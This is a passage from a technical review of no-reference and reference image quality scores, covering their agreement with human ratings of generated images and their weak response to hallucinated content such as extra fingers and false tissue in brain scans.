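*MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for many of these scores. The learned scores were trained on 7,046 photographs from KonIQ-10k, a collection of everyday photographs with human ratings. The table gives rank correlations with ratings for the KonIQ test photographs, smartphone photographs (SPAQ) and artificially damaged photographs (KADID-10k).

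| Score | KonIQ-10k | SPAQ | KADID-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.226 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| NIQE | 0.530 | 0.664 | 0.405 |
| MUSIQ | 0.929 | 0.863 | 0.556 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 0.895 | 0.864 | 0.654 |
| Q-Align | 0.940 | 0.887 | 0.684 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.687 |
| Q-Insight | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.702 |
| Zoom-IQA | 0.922 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| MR-IQA-2 | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.669 |

BRISQUE's 0.226 is far below the 0.940 it reached on LIVE. The likely cause, according to Ghadiyaram and Bovik in *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features*, is that older scores were trained on photographs with a single artificial distortion, while real photographs usually contain complex mixtures of distortions. NIQE, which was not trained on particular kinds of distortion, does better here.

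The newest models have barely improved on DeQA-Score at predicting ratings. Across the six datasets in the comparison, Zoom-IQA averages 0.819 and DeQA-Score 0.813, and Zoom-IQA used additional training annotations. Small differences deserve little weight because most of the entries come from earlier papers. *LLaVA-Assessor* (2026) lists the same values as Li and colleagues for MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA+ and Q-Align, but reports 0.810 instead of 0.687 for DeQA-Score on KADID-10k.

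The newer work aims partly at better explanations. Li and colleagues warn that a model can reach the right rating with reasons that have little to do with the image. In MR-IQA-2, a second model edits the image to correct the faults named in the explanation, and a third scores both versions. The explanation earns credit if the edit improves the score. When they tested explanations this way, MR-IQA-2's raised the score by an average of 0.789, compared with 0.213 for Q-Insight's. With a different editor and judge, the gains were 0.376 and 0.139.

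### What the learned scores still cannot establish

A learned scorer can in principle detect a six-fingered hand, because it processes the whole picture and the large networks behind CLIP-IQA and Q-Align were trained on images of many hands. Unlike BRISQUE's formulas, their design does not make an upside-down negative equivalent to the original.

Whether such a scorer *penalises* the extra finger depends on its training. KonIQ-10k consists of real photographs, so its ratings include almost no examples of people marking images down for impossible anatomy. A scorer trained on them would have to get that preference from its earlier, more general training. MR-IQA-2's reward for explanations doesn't teach it either, because its editor may change only low-level qualities, such as noise or sharpness, and must preserve the content. An explanation therefore gets no reward for pointing out the extra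 finger. Ratings of generated images are a more promising source. *MCIQA-2K* (2026) notes that in two such collections the ratings depend on semantic plausibility as well as low-level damage. Even so, training on them doesn't guarantee that a scorer will agree with people about images from new generators.

Learned scores also depend on their training images. In *HIFC-IQA* (2026), Q-Align reached only 0.668 on KonIQ-10k when trained on the artificially damaged photographs of KADID-10k, compared with 0.940 when trained on KonIQ photographs. A report that gives a Q-Align score should therefore also state the model's training data.

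A low predicted rating can have many causes. Li and colleagues note that real photographs differ in content, aesthetic qualities and shooting conditions as well as in damage. A dull but flawless picture may rate below an attractive one with a small defect, and a single number does not separate aesthetic appeal from damage.

No amount of training can make a score computed from the image alone reflect facts outside the image. Suppose two chest scans are identical pixel for pixel, but one comes from a patient with a lesion and the other from a network that added the lesion to a healthy patient's scan. Any deterministic score computed from the image alone must be the same for both, so telling them apart requires information about the particular patient.

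## Do no-reference scores agree with people about generated images?

BRISQUE was trained on ratings of photographs damaged by blur, noise, compression and transmission errors. A generated image may have none of these faults and still have malformed lettering or plastic-looking skin. BRISQUE's agreement with human ratings of generated images has ranged from moderate to almost none. Neural network scorers match human ratings much better after retraining on rated generated images, but they are still poor at choosing the best of several similar pictures.

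### How people rated the images

Two widely used rating datasets date from 2023, and results on them are now mostly of historical interest. AGIQA-3K contains 2,982 images, and *APEX* lists AttnGAN, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.5 among the models that generated them. *Bringing Textual Prompt to AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2024) describes separate ratings from 0 to 5 for perceptual quality and match to the prompt.

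In *AIGCIQA2023*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had 28 graduate students rate 2,400 images from six generators. The students used sliders to rate each image's quality (clarity, colour and detail), authenticity (whether the image looked real) and correspondence with the prompt.

Some people give higher ratings than others, so the researchers rescaled each person's ratings before averaging them. If a rater's ratings have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rating $r$ becomes

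$$\frac{100}{6}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}+3\right).$$

A 4 from a rater whose scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8 becomes 70.8, and so does a 3 from a stricter rater who averages 2 with the same standard deviation. The converted score depends on the other images in the dataset, so an image that scored 70 in a 2023 dataset may be very different from one that scored 70 in a 2025 dataset.

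Later datasets are larger or more specialised. *AIGIQA-20K* covers 15 generators but combines quality and prompt match in a single rating. *LMM4LMM* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents EvalMi-50K, a set of 50,400 images from 24 generators. Sixteen people rated each image separately for perception and prompt match. In *AGHI-QA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 23 people rated 4,000 generated pictures of humans. Their quality rating combined anatomy, technical faults and aesthetic appeal.

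### From moderate agreement to almost none

The table gives each score's rank correlation with people's quality ratings, except for AIGIQA-20K, where it uses the combined rating. The first three rows come from *ELIQ* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from the papers that introduced the datasets. MUSIQ and Q-Align were trained on part of each dataset's ratings.

| Dataset | BRISQUE | NIQE | MUSIQ | Q-Align |
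|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIQA-3K (2023) | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.820 | 0.852 |
| AIGCIQA2023 | 0.446 | 0.511 | 0.803 | 0.841 |
| AIGIQA-20K (2024) | 0.466 | 0.208 | 0.832 | 0.874 |
| AGHI-QA (2025) | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.776 | – |
| EvalMi-50K (2025) | 0.016 | 0.382 | 0.799 | 0.831 |

On EvalMi-50K, BRISQUE's ranking is almost unrelated to people's. A lack of variety in the images can't explain this, because the generators' average perception ratings range from 29 to 62. The raters considered more than clarity, including colour and authenticity, but NIQE agreed better with the same ratings.

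The figures in the BRISQUE column may not be comparable with each other. The *ELIQ* comparison lists BRISQUE among the scores that learn from ratings and gives it 0.705 on the KonIQ photographs, far above the 0.226 in the comparison described earlier, so it probably used a version refitted to each dataset. The EvalMi-50K figure is for BRISQUE without refitting. Refitting doesn't explain all the differences between BRISQUE results, though, because the paper that introduced AIGCIQA2023 also used BRISQUE without refitting and got 0.624, higher than the 0.446 in the table.

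Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) report the newest correlations in *TIQA*, a study of pictures containing a lot of text. They used ten recent generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, and collected at least 50 ratings per image. They did not test BRISQUE or NIQE. Two general neural-network scorers, TOPIQ and HyperIQA, had correlations of 0.568 and 0.592 with people's ratings of overall quality, without retraining. The scorers processed only the parts of each picture that contained text, so they may do better on whole images.

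### Quality, appeal and match to the prompt

A score computed from the image alone cannot measure how well the image matches its prompt. On EvalMi-50K, the retrained Q-Align's correlation with human ratings was 0.831 for perception but 0.455 for prompt match. VQAScore, which compares an image with its prompt, had correlations of 0.331 for perception and 0.606 for prompt match.

The scorer probably reached 0.455 without receiving the prompt because generators that make better images also tend to match the prompt better. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 recent generators separately on quality, aesthetics and alignment with the prompt. At least 16 of the 18 come in the same order on all three, from GPT Image 2 at the top to GLM Image at the bottom. A scorer that tracked only one of the three could therefore seem to track them all. There are exceptions, such as Kandinsky-3,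 which ranked well on perception but poorly on prompt match in EvalMi-50K.

No-reference scores also agree less with people about authenticity than about quality. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, BRISQUE's correlation with human ratings was 0.624 for quality, 0.471 for authenticity and 0.422 for correspondence.

Aesthetic appeal is harder to test because many datasets lack separate human ratings for it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge images, used Q-Align's predictions to select images across the aesthetic range. Agreement with those predictions would show only that another model resembles Q-Align. On AGHI-QA, scores from a model trained to predict aesthetic appeal had a correlation of only 0.282 with the combined quality rating, so they are a poor substitute for a quality score.

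### Ranking generators is easier than choosing an image

Correlations over a whole dataset partly reflect large differences between generators, which are easy to detect. When Wang and colleagues averaged Q-Align's scores for each of the 24 generators in EvalMi-50K, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.940 with the ranking from people's scores.

No-reference scores are less reliable for choosing among several versions of one picture. Koltsov and colleagues tested this with groups of five images made by the same generator from the same prompt, with different random starting points. Within these groups, TOPIQ and HyperIQA each had an average correlation of 0.280 with overall quality, about half their correlation over the full dataset.

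Despite the weak correlation, the scores were of some use for choosing images. A random choice from each group had an average rating of 3.01 out of 5, and the best possible choice averaged 3.47. TOPIQ's choices averaged 3.14, a gain over random choice of 28% of the possible improvement. HyperIQA's choices averaged 3.09.

### Noise that improves the score

No-reference scores can fail seriously by improving when an image is visibly damaged. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked the image editor Nano Banana Pro to reproduce a picture exactly, then repeated the request on each result. Small errors accumulated, and noise became obvious after about five to ten steps. Lower BRISQUE scores are better, yet in one example the score fell from 34.1 for the clean original to −9.8 after 20 steps. That was better than the score of any of the 13 clean pictures in the study.

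Tang and colleagues tested 23 scores on copies of 12 pictures, comparing the first copy with the 5th, 10th and 20th. For 21 of the scores, including BRISQUE, NIQE, PIQE, MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and Q-Align, at least one later copy scored better than the first. They did not collect people's ratings of the individual copies, but relied on the damage being obvious. They suggest that the scores failed because they were trained on images with different kinds of distortion.

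VisualQuality-R1 and RALI, two recent scorers based on vision-language models, detected the decline every time. But when the editor added a different fruit to a table at each step, RALI's score jumped up and down with the content even as the picture steadily deteriorated.

### Sharpening and image size

BRISQUE's formula shows how sharpening could also improve a score without adding real detail. If sharpening doubles every pixel's difference from its local mean, then in a faint texture with a local standard deviation of 1, the normalised value of a pixel 1 above the mean rises from $1/2 = 0.50$ to $2/3 = 0.67$. In a strong texture with a standard deviation of 20, the value of a pixel 20 above the mean rises only from 0.95 to 0.98. Sharpening therefore raises the small values that blur creates, which makes a blurred picture's statistics more like those of a sharp photograph. This calculation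 gives the direction of the effect on the features but not the change in the final score.

Learned scorers can also misjudge fine detail. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) reports that MUSIQ, MANIQA (another neural-network scorer) and CLIP-IQA often ranked restored photographs differently than viewers did. Its criticism about over-sharpened detail, however, concerns full-reference scores.

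Resizing an image changes what a scorer can detect. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 8 grey levels, shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width and height averages 16 pixels into one and reduces the standard deviation to 2. BRISQUE computes its statistics over a window of fixed pixel size, so they differ for the smaller copy. Scores from generators with different output sizes are therefore hard to compare.

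Koltsov and colleagues measured a related effect when they asked Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to rate lettering. The average correlation between its ratings and people's text ratings within groups of five was 0.049 when the model received the whole image. The correlation rose to 0.249 when they gave the model each piece of text separately and averaged the results.

### Flat illustrations and medical scans

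Clean pictures in the same style can also get very different scores. Two of Tang and colleagues' starting pictures were animation-style images made with the same method, and neither had visible noise. BRISQUE gave −3.18 to a grid of nine portraits and 41.1 to a single standing character. A filter that rejected everything above 40 would remove the standing character and keep the noisy copy that scored −9.8.

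The black background of a medical scan may affect its BRISQUE score, though the lack of colour does not. Every pixel in a uniform background has a normalised value of zero. If the background fills 60% of a scan and the normalised values in the tissue have a variance of 0.8, the overall variance is 0.32. Cropping the scan until the background fills only 30% raises the overall variance to 0.56, although the tissue is unchanged. The background zeros also give the distribution of normalised values a tall peak, which in a photograph would suggest blur.

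This example is a calculation from the formula, and real scans add other differences, such as scanner noise. The correlations in the table come from images made with general text prompts, so they are not evidence that a scorer would agree with radiologists.

### When developers optimise for the score

*The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a contest that hints at what happens when people compete on these scores. Teams enlarged photographs fourfold and were ranked separately on pixel accuracy and on a weighted mix of seven perceptual scores, including NIQE, MANIQA, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA. The team VEPG came second on the perceptual scores but 25th on pixel accuracy. Its NIQE of 2.92 was better than the overall winner's 3.62.

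This doesn't prove that VEPG exploited the scores. Blau and Michaeli showed that improving an image's appearance can reduce its accuracy, so VEPG's images may actually have looked better. Independent viewers would have to judge the images to separate the two explanations.

An automatic editing system could accidentally favor damaged images. Tang and colleagues note that the evaluation of some such systems relies heavily on BRISQUE and NIQE. A program that selected the version with the lowest BRISQUE score would have chosen the noisy copy over its clean original.

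### Does retraining work for new generators?

The usual reply to these criticisms is that scorers need training on generated images. The high correlations for MUSIQ and Q-Align in the table support this, but both scorers were trained and tested on images from the same generators. Developers need to know whether such training still helps when a new generator appears.

Koltsov and colleagues tested this by retraining general scorers, first on automatic labels and then on 9,000 rated pieces of text from 12 generators. They then ran the scorers on images from ten other generators. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and ratings of text quality. ANTIQA is their own scorer, designed for lettering.

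| Scorer | New generators, before retraining | New generators, after retraining | Familiar generators, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPIQ | 0.470 | 0.749 | 0.879 |
| HyperIQA | 0.497 | 0.739 | 0.875 |
| ANTIQA | – | 0.837 | 0.935 |

Most of the benefit remained on unfamiliar generators, although all three scorers did worse than on familiar ones. Part of that drop may come from a change in the task, since the last column covers single pieces of text, while the others cover all the text in an image.

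Retraining did not help the general scorers choose the best overall picture from a group of five. TOPIQ's average correlation fell from 0.280 to 0.263, and HyperIQA's from 0.280 to 0.276. ANTIQA reached 0.340, and its choices achieved 65% of the possible improvement in overall rating. Its advantage may be smaller for pictures with little text.

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that human ratings go out of date because each generation of models changes what people consider good. Their scorer, ELIQ, is trained on pairs of better and worse images that a program can regenerate whenever generators improve. Trained without human ratings, ELIQ produced scores that correlated with them at 0.801 on AGIQA-3K, 0.767 on AIGCIQA2023 and 0.786 on AIGIQA-20K. However, its training images came mainly from newer generators than those in the test sets, so these results don't show that it will work on future ones.

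### Which artefacts do the scores catch?

An experiment with ELIQ suggests that conventional image faults account for much of the agreement. A version trained only on these faults, such as JPEG compression, noise and poor colour or composition, had a correlation of 0.796 with ratings of visual quality. A version trained only on faults produced by generators, such as images decoded before the diffusion process had finished, reached 0.782, and training on both kinds gave 0.801. A scorer can therefore agree well with these ratings without being trained on generators' own faults.

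A score that detects one generator's artefacts may miss another's. Tang and colleagues repeated their copying test with other editors. PIQE detected the decline for every starting picture with Qwen Image Edit, which simplified textures, but failed on almost all of them with Nano Banana 2 Fast, which added wrinkles along the edges of objects. They did not run VisualQuality-R1 on these images, so they have shown that it works only on the noise from Nano Banana Pro.

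These scores are most dependable for detecting strong blur, compression or simple random noise across a whole picture, especially when comparing versions with the same content and size. BRISQUE and NIQE are unreliable for the textured noise that image editors add, and most learned scorers can also miss it. Detecting malformed lettering requires a scorer trained on examples of it, preferably one that examines the text up close.

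## Do any of these scores respond to hallucinated content?

FID responds to hallucinated content in some tests but not reliably, and learned single-image scores hardly respond at all. A score may respond to blur and noise but not to a sixth finger on a hand. Testing this requires images whose false content can be identified without the score. Researchers have done this by counting objects, altering medical scans and comparing enlarged photographs with the originals.

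### Counting fingers

Fu and colleagues built three training sets, together called CountHalluSet, in which the number of objects follows a fixed rule. ToyShape has 30,000 images of white triangles, squares and pentagons on black. SimObject has 30,000 computer-rendered pictures of mugs, apples and clocks on a table. Every image in these two sets contains at least one object but never two of the same kind. RealHand has 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing five fingers. If a diffusion model trained on one of these sets produces two apples or six fingers, the image breaks the rule that its training data follows.

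Some generated hands are too malformed for their fingers to be counted, so Fu and colleagues trained one network to decide whether a hand was clear enough and another to locate the fingertips. When three people checked 500 images, the first network was right more than 96% of the time and the second more than 99%. The method then classified each generated hand as correct, a visible failure or a counting error. It checks only the number of fingers, so a hand with two thumbs and three other fingers still passes.

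The experiment kept the trained model fixed and varied the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image. A first-order solver treats the path from noise to image as straight within each step, while a second-order solver allows for its curvature. Ancestral sampling takes 1,000 small steps and adds fresh noise along the way. The first two columns of percentages below come from Fu and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from those two.

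| Sampler | Steps | Counting errors | Visible failures | Counting errors among clear hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 12.95% | 18.06% | 15.8% |
| First-order | 50 | 13.85% | 12.51% | 15.8% |
| First-order | 100 | 14.55% | 10.63% | 16.3% |
| Second-order | 25 | 14.48% | 9.33% | 16.0% |
| Second-order | 50 | 15.99% | 7.22% | 17.2% |
| Second-order | 100 | 15.43% | 8.94% | 16.9% |
| Ancestral | 1,000 | 10.75% | 2.39% | 11.0% |

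FID ranked the six solver settings in the same order as their total failure rates, from the first-order solver at 25 steps (worst) to the second-order solver at 50 (best). In 10,000 hands, switching from the worst setting to the best would mean about 1,080 fewer visible failures but 300 more hands with the wrong number of fingers. More hands were correct overall, but the lower FID would mislead someone who cared mainly about anatomy.

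More than half of the rise in counting errors occurred because the better sampler produced more clear hands, and errors can be counted only in clear hands. If the error rate among clear hands had stayed at 15.8%, the overall rate would still have risen to 14.7%. The remaining 1.3 percentage points are modest evidence that clear hands had more errors, since the network that judged clarity could be wrong up to 4% of the time.

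Across the sampler settings, FID closely tracked visible failures, with every correlation above 0.94. Its Pearson correlation with counting errors was 0.88 for SimObject, where a better FID came with fewer errors, but −0.91 for RealHand, where a better FID came with more.

These correlations are based on very few data points. The $p$-values for hands are consistent with a sample of six solver settings, all applied to one trained model. Adding ancestral sampling as a seventh changed the correlation with counting errors from −0.91 to 0.06. The results show that FID doesn't reliably indicate whether finger counts are correct, but they don't establish that improving FID makes the counts worse.

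Fu and colleagues report that MUSIQ, the learned single-image score, was also strongly related to visible failures but only weakly related to counting errors.

They also trained a model to generate each hand together with a mask of its outline. With the second-order solver at 50 steps, this reduced counting errors from 15.99% to 9.66%, although the new model also had 50% more training. They then adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a similar way. With a first-order solver at 25 steps, the masks reduced counting errors from 33.6% to 28.4%, but FID worsened from 61.5 to 70.7. Visible failures also rose from 0.6% to 9.5%, which could explain the worse FID.

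That explanation doesn't fit the adapted model's other results. Increasing the first-order steps from 25 to 100 roughly halved its visible failures, to 4.9%, but FID rose further, to 102.4, as counting errors reached 41.5%. Across the model's six solver settings, FID has a rank correlation of 0.94 with counting errors and −0.71 with visible failures. The original hand model showed the reverse pattern. FID can therefore rise with either kind of fault, depending on what else changes in the images.

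### A blurred tumour edge

A fault in a medical image can be small but important. Deo and colleagues introduced such faults into real brain scans on which experts had outlined the tumours. In one test, they blurred only a band along each tumour's edge, because the edge matters for planning surgery and radiotherapy. In a second test, they altered the brightness inside the tumour in rings around its centre.

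To estimate the practical effect, they ran a segmentation network, which draws its own outline of the tumour. The usual measure of such an outline is the Dice score,

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ is the area inside the network's outline and $B$ the area inside the correct one. A perfect match scores 1. Generated images have no correct outline, so Deo and colleagues trained another network to predict the Dice score from an image and an outline. Its training examples were real scans with outlines damaged to varying degrees, for which they could calculate the true score.

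| Change to the scans | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred tumour edge | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.845 |
| Altered brightness inside the tumour | 0.934 | 0.902 | 0.881 |

The predicted Dice score fell from 0.948 for unaltered scans, while FID, KID, precision, recall, density, coverage and most of the other scores barely moved. Only the $C_T$ score, a test for copied training data, stood out. BRISQUE was not among the 19 scores compared.

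Their chart of these results exaggerates the contrast because it standardises each score's percentage change against the changes in the other scores. If one score out of 19 changes much more than the rest, its standardised value is $\sqrt{18} = 4.24$ and each of the others is about −0.24, which are almost exactly the values in the chart. The chart would look the same whether FID had changed by 0.1% or 5%, as long as $C_T$ had changed far more. But Deo and colleagues describe even the change in $C_T$ as minimal, so the change in FID must have been smaller still.

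The fall from 0.948 to 0.845 is an estimate. The network that predicts Dice scores was trained on unblurred scans, so blur might lower its predictions even when the outline is accurate. The altered scans already had expert outlines, so calculating the true Dice scores would have been a stronger test.

A blurred edge is also closer to an artefact than to a hallucination. Deo and colleagues tested something closer to hallucination, which they call mode invention, by making the contrast between grey and white matter physically implausible. This time FID and related distances responded, while the predicted segmentation quality stayed between 0.907 and 0.909. The segmentation network traced blood vessels, a task that may not depend much on that contrast. Together, the two tests suggest that FID depends more on how much of an image changes than on whether the change matters medically.

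FID also gave misleading results about whole sets of scans. It appeared to improve when Deo and colleagues removed the rarest of three arrangements of blood vessels. A GAN also had better values than a VAE on several distances, but its predicted segmentation quality was only 0.67, against 0.86 for the VAE. A diffusion model reached 0.91, about the same as real scans. A good result on this test shows that a network can trace vessels in the images, which could be possible even if the anatomy were false.

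Some of the paper's definitions are unreliable. For example, it describes $\mathrm{FD}_\infty$ as a worst-case distance, but Chong and Forsyth, whom it cites, defined it as the FID extrapolated to an unlimited number of images.

### Why restoration programs invent detail

A program that restores a degraded image must choose among many possible originals. Suppose two originals are equally likely, and one pixel has a brightness of 0 in the first and 100 in the second. The program can minimise its expected squared error by choosing the average, 50, which gives a squared error of $50^2 = 2{,}500$ in either case. Averaging like this across a whole picture makes it look blurred.

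Choosing one of the two originals at random gives a sharp picture, but it is wrong half the time. The squared error is then either 0 or 10,000, for an average of 5,000. The doubling is general. If $y$ is the degraded image, $X$ the true pixel value and $\hat X$ an independent random choice from the possibilities that $y$ allows, in proportion to their probabilities, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\hat X)^2 \mid y\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(X \mid y),$$

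while the average has an expected squared error of only $\mathrm{Var}(X \mid y)$.

This is a simple case of the perception-distortion trade-off. Blau and Michaeli describe the general case with the function

$$P(D) = \min_{p(\hat x \mid y)} d\big(p_X,\, p_{\hat X}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big] \le D.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures distortion, the difference between an original and its restoration, and $d$ measures how far the restorations as a group depart from natural images. $P(D)$ is the lowest $d$ that any program can achieve without exceeding an average distortion of $D$. The function never rises as $D$ grows. For many choices of $d$ it is also convex, so near the minimum distortion, a small increase in distortion can allow a large gain in natural appearance.

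Optimizing a generator for natural-looking results therefore encourages invented detail. In the two-pixel example, the sharp picture looks equally natural whether the random choice was right or wrong, so a measure of natural appearance cannot distinguish the two outcomes. A comparison with the original should distinguish them easily, since the error is zero if the choice was right and large if it was wrong.

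### Sharp false tissue against a slight blur

Even measures that use the original often miss false content. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HalluGen* by creating 2,900 brain images with deliberate hallucinations. They simulated the output of a cheap, low-quality scanner and restored it with a diffusion model. During the restoration, they pushed the result away from the truth in one to three small patches per image, while the model kept removing noise, which made the false tissue look realistic. Two experts who tried to tell these images from ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

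The images contain two kinds of hallucination. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the process that turns a good scan $x$ into a poor one, $\mathcal{A}(x)$. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the poor scan, because degrading the restored image $\hat x$ does not reproduce that scan, so $\mathcal{A}(\hat x) \ne \mathcal{A}(x)$. An extrinsic hallucination is false but agrees with the poor scan, so $\mathcal{A}(\hat x) = \mathcal{A}(x)$ although $\hat x \ne x$.

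Kim and colleagues measured FID and the overlap (1 is a perfect match) between true and restored tissue inside the altered patches. They also tried two simpler ways of introducing errors.

| Images | FID | Tissue overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restorations | 0.32 | 0.861 |
| Patches rotated at random | 0.32 | 0.393 |
| HalluGen, three versions | 0.36–0.43 | 0.362–0.367 |
| Noise added to the poor scan | 0.48 | 0.721 |

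Rotating the patches sharply reduced the tissue overlap but left FID unchanged. The images with added noise had the worst FID, although their tissue was much closer to the truth than in the other altered images. FID dilutes faults that occur in only a few images, but here every image had a fault that covered a small part of it. The *HalluGen* (2026) supplement gives the patches as 16 to 24 pixels wide in 256 by 256 pixel images, so even three of the largest would cover only 2.6% of the image.

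Kim and colleagues then tested measures that compare each restoration with its original. The AUROC columns below show how well each measure separated hallucinated images from ordinary restorations (guessing gives 0.5). For the last two columns, they blurred the ordinary restorations by increasing amounts and recorded how often the blurred images still scored better than the hallucinated ones.

| Measure | AUROC, intrinsic | AUROC, extrinsic | Blurred image better, intrinsic | Blurred image better, extrinsic |
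|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| DISTS (structure and texture) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LPIPS, SSIM and DISTS usually gave the better value to the sharp image with false tissue. PSNR did so in individual examples that Kim and colleagues show, but not in most comparisons with intrinsic hallucinations. The 0.21 for MS-SSIM means that images with extrinsic hallucinations usually scored closer to the originals than the ordinary restorations did, so some other difference between the two groups must have outweighed the false patches.

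The trade-off explains why a program invents detail. PSNR can reward that detail when it covers only a small part of the image, even though PSNR is based on squared error, which blur minimises on average. Suppose false tissue covers 1% of an image and is wrong by 50 grey levels there, while the rest is perfect. The mean squared error is $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$. A slight blur that changes every pixel by 6 levels gives 36. Higher PSNR is better, and the false image scores 34.2 decibels against 32.6 for the blurred one.

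In a supplementary experiment that supports this explanation, Kim and colleagues built a measure that compares the features of an image and its original patch by patch. With a plain average over patches, the measure detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.52. Giving the most different patches more weight raised this to 0.64, and also filtering out the finest detail raised it to 0.78, so plain averaging had hidden information that the comparison contained.

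The pattern also appeared in the mistakes of real restoration programs. On 300 outputs that people had labelled, PSNR had an AUROC of 0.58 and LPIPS 0.42. Such labels are uncertain, however. When two experts marked the false regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The artificial hallucinations avoid that problem, but they cover only healthy adult brains, so they include no lesions that a program removed or changed.

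### Can single-image scores predict human ratings of hallucination?

Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, tested no-reference scores against people's judgments of false content. They shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height, then enlarged them with six generative programs. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated the hallucination in each from 1 to 5. They were told to consider changes in content and visual attributes but to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise. Each image received about 20 ratings.

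The table gives rank correlations with those ratings. Positive values mean that a better score went with less hallucination.

| Method | Uses the original? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | No | −0.008 |
| Q-Insight | No | 0.080 |
| DeQA-Score | No | 0.145 |
| CLIP-IQA | No | 0.168 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | No | 0.175 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.083 |
| PSNR | Yes | 0.162 |
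| Distance between CLIP features | Yes | 0.282 |
| Vision-language model asked for a rating | Yes | 0.497 |
| VHA | Yes | 0.618 |

DeQA-Score reached 0.941 on ratings of photographic quality in the comparison described earlier, but only 0.145 here. In one example, an enlargement that had changed the texture of a knitted fabric got the better MUSIQ score. Comparing with the original does not always catch such changes. In another example, an enlargement that had turned a building into a rock formation got the better PSNR.

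The low correlations do not simply reflect inconsistent raters, because VHA, the method that Ryou and colleagues propose, predicted the same ratings much better. A vision-language model writes questions and answers about the original, covering objects and text as well as colour, shape and texture. For each question $q$ and answer $a$, the method calculates

$$s(I; q, a) = \ell(I; q, a) - \ell(\varnothing; q, a),$$

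where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's words, first with the image $I$ and then with no image. A lower value for the enlargement than for the original suggests that the program lost or changed something. Questions written about the enlargement work in the opposite direction and can reveal additions. The method therefore checks particular facts, which a general measure of similarity or quality does not do.

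*Hallucination Score* (2025), an earlier test, found that images with better MUSIQ scores tended to contain slightly more hallucination, as rated by the vision-language model GPT-4o (correlation −0.23). A simple measure of sharpness gave almost the same result (−0.22). GPT-4o rated the output of four enlargement programs, each tested on about 3,000 images, with the originals for comparison. On 276 images that 11 people had also rated, its ratings differed from the human average by about as much as an individual person's did.

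Sharper images have more detail that could be false, while a blurred enlargement may contain no invented detail. MUSIQ's correlation was also negative within the images from each of the four programs in that test, from −0.10 to −0.26, so the overall result is not explained by the inclusion of one older program of the kind that produces blur. Using MUSIQ to choose among enlargements could therefore slightly increase the amount of invented content.

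### NLL and BRISQUE

No published study appears to have tested either NLL or BRISQUE against images labelled for hallucinations, so conclusions about these scores have to rest on how they work and on results for related scores.

Even the learned scores that Ryou and colleagues tested had almost no relation to the hallucination ratings, and BRISQUE is unlikely to do better, because a false region with ordinary texture hardly changes its features. BRISQUE could show some correlation if a generator's false content also had unusual texture.

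The closest evidence on likelihood comes from Deo and colleagues' brain-scan tests, which included a score based on the density of image features. That score barely changed when they blurred the tumour edges. HalluGen creates hallucinations by pushing an image away from the truth, but after each push the diffusion model moves the image back towards what is probable under its training data, and the last ten steps include no push. A density model trained on the same scans should therefore assign the finished hallucinations fairly ordinary likelihoods, but nobody has reported their NLL.

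CountHalluSet would allow a direct test of whether NLL responds to hallucinations. The ToyShape generator works on pixels, so an evaluator could compute a bound on the NLL of each image, and the network that counts the shapes is more than 99.9% accurate. Some hallucinated images might have a lower NLL, and so a better score, than correct ones. For example, a completely black image breaks the ToyShape rule, because every training image has at least one shape. If a generator produced that exact image once in a thousand times, the image's NLL would be $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. If a third of the output had a single shape, divided equally among three kinds of shape and 10,000 positions, each of those correct images would have an NLL of about 16.5 bits.

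## What can flag a single hallucinated image when no reference exists?

Likelihood, FID and BRISQUE predate the search for hallucinations, and none suits it well. Newer methods are designed to detect false content directly. Some examine how the generator behaves while it forms an image, and others compare the image with a scanner's raw measurement or a known rule, such as that a hand has five fingers. Several methods that researchers present as hallucination measures require the true image, so they can test a restoration program in the laboratory but cannot flag an individual patient's scan.

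### Samples that fall between clusters

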